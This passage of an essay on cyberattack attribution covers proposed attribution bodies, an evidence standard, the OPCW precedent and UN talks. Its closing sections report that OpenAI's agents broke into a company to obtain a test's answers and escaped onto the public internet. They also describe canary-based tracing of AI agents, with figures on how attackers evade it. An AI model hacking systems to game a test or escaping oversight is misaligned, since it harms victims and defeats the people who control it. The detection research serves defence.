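| Microsoft, 2016 | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | Their experts take part, including some from all five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| RAND, 2017 | Experts from companies, universities and research organisations | They can volunteer evidence but cannot be members |

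The body Microsoft proposed would have worked by consensus, according to CyberScoop. Russia and China are permanent members of the Security Council, so their experts could presumably have blocked any finding against their own governments. Another Microsoft paper, *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online*, avoids this problem by proposing a non-governmental organisation that could consult government experts but would give no government a veto. The organisation would take only the most serious cases, such as attacks on power and water utilities or on the systems that settle payments between banks.

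Microsoft also paid for the RAND study *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), which gave three reasons for excluding states from the attribution body. Governments often will not publish their evidence, they make accusations for political purposes, and they would steer the body away from cases that might expose their own hacking. The Internet Governance Project (2017) noted that people give many of the same reasons for keeping governments from running the internet.

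RAND's consortium would have 20 to 40 members, with fewer than ten usually working on a case. Suggested members include Microsoft and CrowdStrike from the United States, Kaspersky from Russia, and Huawei and ZTE from China. A victim would ask for an investigation and give the team access to its network records. Members would analyse the evidence separately, then compare results. They would let the parties respond before publishing a finding. The finding would state a level of confidence and be published with any minority opinion. Members would not recommend a punishment.

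### Secret sources, membership and speed

Without governments, the consortium would have no intercepted calls or informants. Davis and colleagues accept that it would fail in some cases as a result, and suggest that it should then say publicly that it needs government intelligence. They argue that private researchers have often identified attackers without such intelligence, and cite the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures as an example. But the companies that jointly investigated that attack linked it to the Lazarus Group and did not go as far as blaming the North Korean state. The FBI did blame North Korea, and it withheld some of its evidence to protect its sources.

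Membership may be an even bigger obstacle. In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr (2020) expects that China and its allies would be hard to recruit, and that much of the world would distrust the body without them. She adds that joining a largely Western organisation could be dangerous for experts in some countries. The list of possible members is also out of date, since it includes Kaspersky, whose software the United States banned from sale in 2024.

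Davis and colleagues hope that a wide enough mix of members would stop any government from controlling the result through a friendly company. That might keep the findings impartial, but it would not make Moscow or Beijing accept them. Beijing could quote a Chinese member's dissent. A Chinese member's signature on a finding against China would be unusually persuasive, as Kaspersky's report on SolarWinds was, because the signer could face serious consequences.

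A large body would also be slow. When hackers stole emails from the US Democratic Party, CrowdStrike blamed Russia in June 2016 and the US government did so in October. Eichensehr doubts that a body made up of everyone who eventually accused Russia would have reported before the November election. She would still welcome one alongside existing investigators, because it could confirm or correct their early findings. Its conclusions would be useful for sanctions, which governments take months to prepare, but would come too late for a president deciding within days whether to move ships towards Taiwan.

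Governments may not want such a body either. Lawfare's *Microsoft Proposes an Independent Body for Making Attribution Judgments* notes that Charney and colleagues themselves expected governments to be reluctant to give outsiders power over politically important findings. A legal critique, *The Digital Geneva Convention* (2019), objected that Microsoft's call overlooked existing international mechanisms. States could take a dispute over a cyberattack to the International Court of Justice, but the court can hear it only if both sides have accepted its authority.

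### Eichensehr's evidence standard

Eichensehr proposes an alternative that needs no new institution. An accuser would have a legal duty to publish enough evidence for outsiders to check the charge and to show that it is more likely than not true. More serious charges would require more evidence, especially if the accuser meant to use force in self-defence.

Eichensehr's model is the 2013 report in which Mandiant exposed a Chinese army unit. It included more than 3,000 technical indicators, such as domain names and malware fingerprints, that others could look for in their own networks. American indictments are often detailed but contain fewer indicators, and the reasons given for sanctions are usually even less detailed. She suggests publishing a technical advisory alongside indictments and sanctions. An accuser could keep its best sources secret as long as the rest of its evidence met the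 standard.

Outsiders can check an accusation by repeating the accuser's analysis or by adding records of their own. Repeating the analysis catches honest mistakes. Outsiders found a flaw this way in CVERC's case for blaming Dark Power, which they could check because CVERC had published the five shared addresses. A rival state that suspects forgery would find outsiders' own records more convincing, unless it thinks the outsiders are part of the plot.

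Publishing can also prompt the accuser to say more. After the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack, a small American company called Norse claimed that an insider had done it. The FBI did not change its conclusion, but it eventually released more of its reasons.

The standard would apply to every accuser. The Harbin police would have had to publish evidence against the three alleged NSA employees, and the Five Eyes would have had to explain in 2023 why they thought Volt Typhoon was Chinese. Poorer countries would find the standard harder to meet than the United States or China would, which is one reason Eichensehr sees a use for an international body that could help them investigate.

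She also argues that having many investigators helps because different audiences trust different ones. In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, she points out that a sceptical researcher may believe a detailed company report more readily than a brief government statement. A Chinese company might also help investigate Russia, even if it would never help investigate China. This makes her approach more practical than RAND's, but Chinese investigators, who could best persuade Beijing, would still have the least freedom to accuse it.

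A government would follow the standard only if it thought it had to. When Eichensehr wrote, the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands were resisting any such legal duty. She thought they could change this quickly by citing international law whenever they published evidence, but they have little incentive to do so while their allies accept accusations without evidence.

### What happened when the OPCW named culprits

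The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a real-world test of an international body that names culprits. Davis and colleagues considered it as a model in 2017 but rejected it because its authority comes from a treaty, and the United States had said it would not support a treaty banning cyber weapons. At the time, the OPCW also had no general power to name culprits.

Russia had once supported this kind of investigation. In 2015 it voted in the Security Council to let the UN and the OPCW jointly identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the investigators blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate that autumn, and the investigation closed.

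The OPCW's members could act without Russia's consent because they decide by vote. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff name culprits in Syria. Russia voted against the decision, called it illegitimate and said only the Security Council could grant such a power.

Syria refused to let the new team into the country, so the investigators relied on interviews, samples, satellite images and the remains of munitions. In January 2023 they reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine cylinders that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. Russia, which had claimed that the attack was staged, rejected the report. It had already used leaked objections by former OPCW inspectors to an earlier report on Douma. RAND's consortium would publish its minority opinions, so an accused state could use such objections without a leak.

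The findings still had consequences. In April 2021, after the team's first report, the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to a member. In 2024 the team blamed the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack, which makes it harder to argue that the investigators existed only to accuse Damascus. After President Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government inherited a detailed public record of what the old government had done, and began cooperating with the OPCW. The OPCW persuaded most of the governments taking part in the vote, or at least gave them a justification for acting, without ever persuading Russia.

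A cyber version would be weaker in two ways. First, investigators could compare the sarin from Khan Shaykhun with ingredients from the declared stockpile that Syria had surrendered for destruction in 2013 and 2014, but no state has handed over its hacking tools. Second, the accused state was Syria, an ally of Russia, and not Russia itself. After the 2018 poisoning of a former GRU officer in England, the OPCW confirmed which nerve agent the attackers had used but did not identify them. Russia proposed a joint investigation with Britain, but Britain opposed it and the OPCW's executive council voted it down. Accusers can be as unwilling as the accused to share an investigation.

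### What the UN talks have settled

The UN's cybersecurity talks include both Russia and China but work by consensus, so neither can be outvoted as Russia was at the OPCW. In 2021 all UN members endorsed the standards of behaviour the experts had drawn up in 2015, including the one on substantiating accusations. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* calls these standards politically binding but says agreeing on them has not been enough.

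The working group that followed adopted its final report in July 2025. It agreed to replace itself with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which was to start work in 2026 and also decide by consensus. The report did not set up any body to investigate attacks or judge evidence. The talks' most practical result for attribution is a directory of official contacts, launched in 2024, which governments can use to ask each other about an incident, though the answers may not be truthful.

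The main powers still disagree about what an accuser owes the accused:

- Russia wants a binding treaty on cybersecurity and says that accusers must produce proof.
- China wants rules on proof before states apply the laws of war to cyberattacks.
- Western governments generally say that existing law is enough and that each state decides for itself whom to blame. Smith (2017), then Microsoft's president, noted that even a G7 statement he welcomed stressed states' ability to make their own determinations.

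The Russian and Chinese demand for proof is reasonable, but it also suits governments that other states often accuse. When American prosecutors supplied some details, neither government engaged with them in public. China's practice has also changed more than its argument. Eichensehr cites Chinese officials who used to say that attribution was nearly impossible, yet in 2025 the Harbin police accused individuals by name. Now that China also makes accusations, it may have more use for a standard that both sides could meet.

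Unofficial talks have gone a little further. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and a Shanghai institute published a joint collection of papers on public attribution. Its introduction acknowledges that the two countries disagree even about how the dispute began. Scholars who can write about the problem together might one day examine a real case together, though it would be easier to start with an old one.

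### Tracing an agent to its owner's account

Investigators of an attack by AI agents can put text where the agents will read it, an option that earlier investigations lacked. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes using such text to find the account behind an agent. This works only when the agent runs on a model hosted by a company that keeps records.

In the simplest version, the victim or an investigator places an invented reference code, such as "RMA-7T4Q19", in a web page or message that the agent will read. The agent passes the text to its model, so the code ends up in the model company's records. The investigator gives the company the code and the approximate time, and the company searches its records for the code. The researchers call such planted signals canaries. In tests where nobody filtered the agent's input, the search recovered every code planted in conversations and in the pages of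 simulated hacking targets.

A careful attacker can remove the codes by having another program rewrite everything before it reaches the model. The researchers therefore also tested signals based on meaning, such as an unusual combination of a page's purpose, layout and style. They planted five of these signals at a time and counted a match when the search found at least three or four.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found when the attacker knew the list of possible signals | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
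|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking tests | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The attacker in the fourth column knew which signals investigators might use, but not which five they had planted. Such an attacker could evade the search more reliably by discarding every input that contained too many possible signals, but this would make the agent less useful. In the hacking tests, with seven planted signals, it meant discarding about 43% of ordinary sessions.

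The false matches are a serious problem for an accusation. If 10,000 sessions were active at the time and one belonged to the attacker, the false-match rate from the hacking test would produce about 360 wrong matches and, most likely, the right one. The researchers estimated that rate from only 150 unmarked sessions. Stricter settings produce fewer wrong matches but miss more attackers. The researchers present the results as a list for the company to review, not as a verdict.

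The method assumes the company searches honestly and reports what it finds. If an American company told Beijing it had found no match, Chinese investigators could not verify the claim.

They could check a positive answer more easily with a small change to the procedure. The victim could keep the code secret, send the company only a digital fingerprint of it, and ask for the code itself. Nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to a long random code, so a correct answer would be strong evidence that the company had the code in its records. The researchers did not test this, and it would work only for exact codes. The accuser would also remain under suspicion, because somebody trying to frame a customer could open an account and type in the code.

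The method still improves on the Swarmchasers' questioning of Tencent's agents, because a company that returns a secret code could hardly have guessed it.

### Separating the system, the deployer and the commander

An account still does not show whether a state was responsible. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the Tripartite Attribution Framework, which divides that question into three findings. Technical attribution identifies whose system carried out the attack, operational attribution identifies which unit or commander deployed it, and command attribution establishes whether the commander knew, or should have known, what kinds of acts the system would carry out. An investigator can establish one without the others.

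Malik and colleagues applied the framework to three older operations. They rated the technical evidence strong for Stuxnet, sufficient for NotPetya and weak for Volt Typhoon. They found that none of the three met the operational or command tests on the public record. They describe Volt Typhoon as the most AI-intensive of the three, but the American advisories describe stolen passwords and ordinary Windows commands. Their claim that legal attribution was "eventually resolvable" in two of the cases also fits poorly with their ratings.

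The framework is more useful for showing what would follow if AI agents acted without orders. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its own armed forces and agencies do, whatever tools they use. If a military cyber unit lost control of its agents, the state would still be responsible, even if nobody had chosen the target. If the agents belonged to a private company, the victim would have to show that the state effectively controlled the operation. In a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that even financing and equipping the rebels and helping to choose their targets did not meet that test.

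Two rivals could therefore agree that a Chinese or American system had caused the damage without settling whether anyone had ordered it. Tencent made a similar partial admission when it accepted that it ran the agents but denied that they used its models. Such an agreement could be enough for the two governments to cooperate on stopping the agents, as RAND's participants wanted.

A distrustful rival could check only part of this. It could check the technical finding against traces on its own networks, but the operational finding requires a record of who authorised the deployment, which would be in the accused state's files. If nobody had ordered the attack, there might be no record, and the rival could not tell whether one had been hidden or had never existed.

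Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. A record made before any dispute would be harder to fake. But of the six democratic oversight bodies they examined, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today, and China has no comparable body. A rival state would also be unlikely to believe the accused state's own legislators.

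### Watching for runaway agents from outside

Public records reduce this dependence on the accused and the accuser. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether outsiders could use such records to detect an AI system that has escaped human control. It reports interviews with 14 specialists and identifies 12 kinds of traces, including conversations that users post online, unexpected connections between servers, and differences between what an agent reports and what it does.

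Some of the traces might help distinguish an accident from an ordered attack. The specialists considered it a sign of an accident when an agent does far more than its task requires, or uses a state's level of skill for a trivial purpose. OpenAI's agents fit this description because they broke into a company to find the answers to a test. An intelligence service could imitate this pattern by giving its agents a trivial cover task, but it would then have to explain why they had also attacked something valuable.

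In their paper of 23 June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues noted that they could not test their methods on a confirmed case. OpenAI's agents reached the public internet about two weeks later. The Swarmchasers' work that autumn showed that outsiders can sometimes trace agents in this way. Researchers in Beijing or Moscow could have read the same records on urlquery.net without asking Tencent, OpenAI or any government. They would still have had to trust the site, but it had saved the records before any dispute about them began.

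Few agents will leave such a convenient trail. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that public sources alone are not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that many of the best traces are in companies' private records. The specialists had most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. Those companies have the clearest view of the traffic, but a rival state may distrust them as much as it distrusts the developers. If the agents run on their operator's own computers, outsiders can see much less.

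The paper proposes an international network of monitors, independent of AI developers and of any single country. Charities could fund it at first. The network would have the same membership problem as RAND's consortium, but it could begin with public records and would not need a victim's permission. Chinese and American members could each collect the records and compare them, ideally before an incident gave either side a reason to tamper with its copy.
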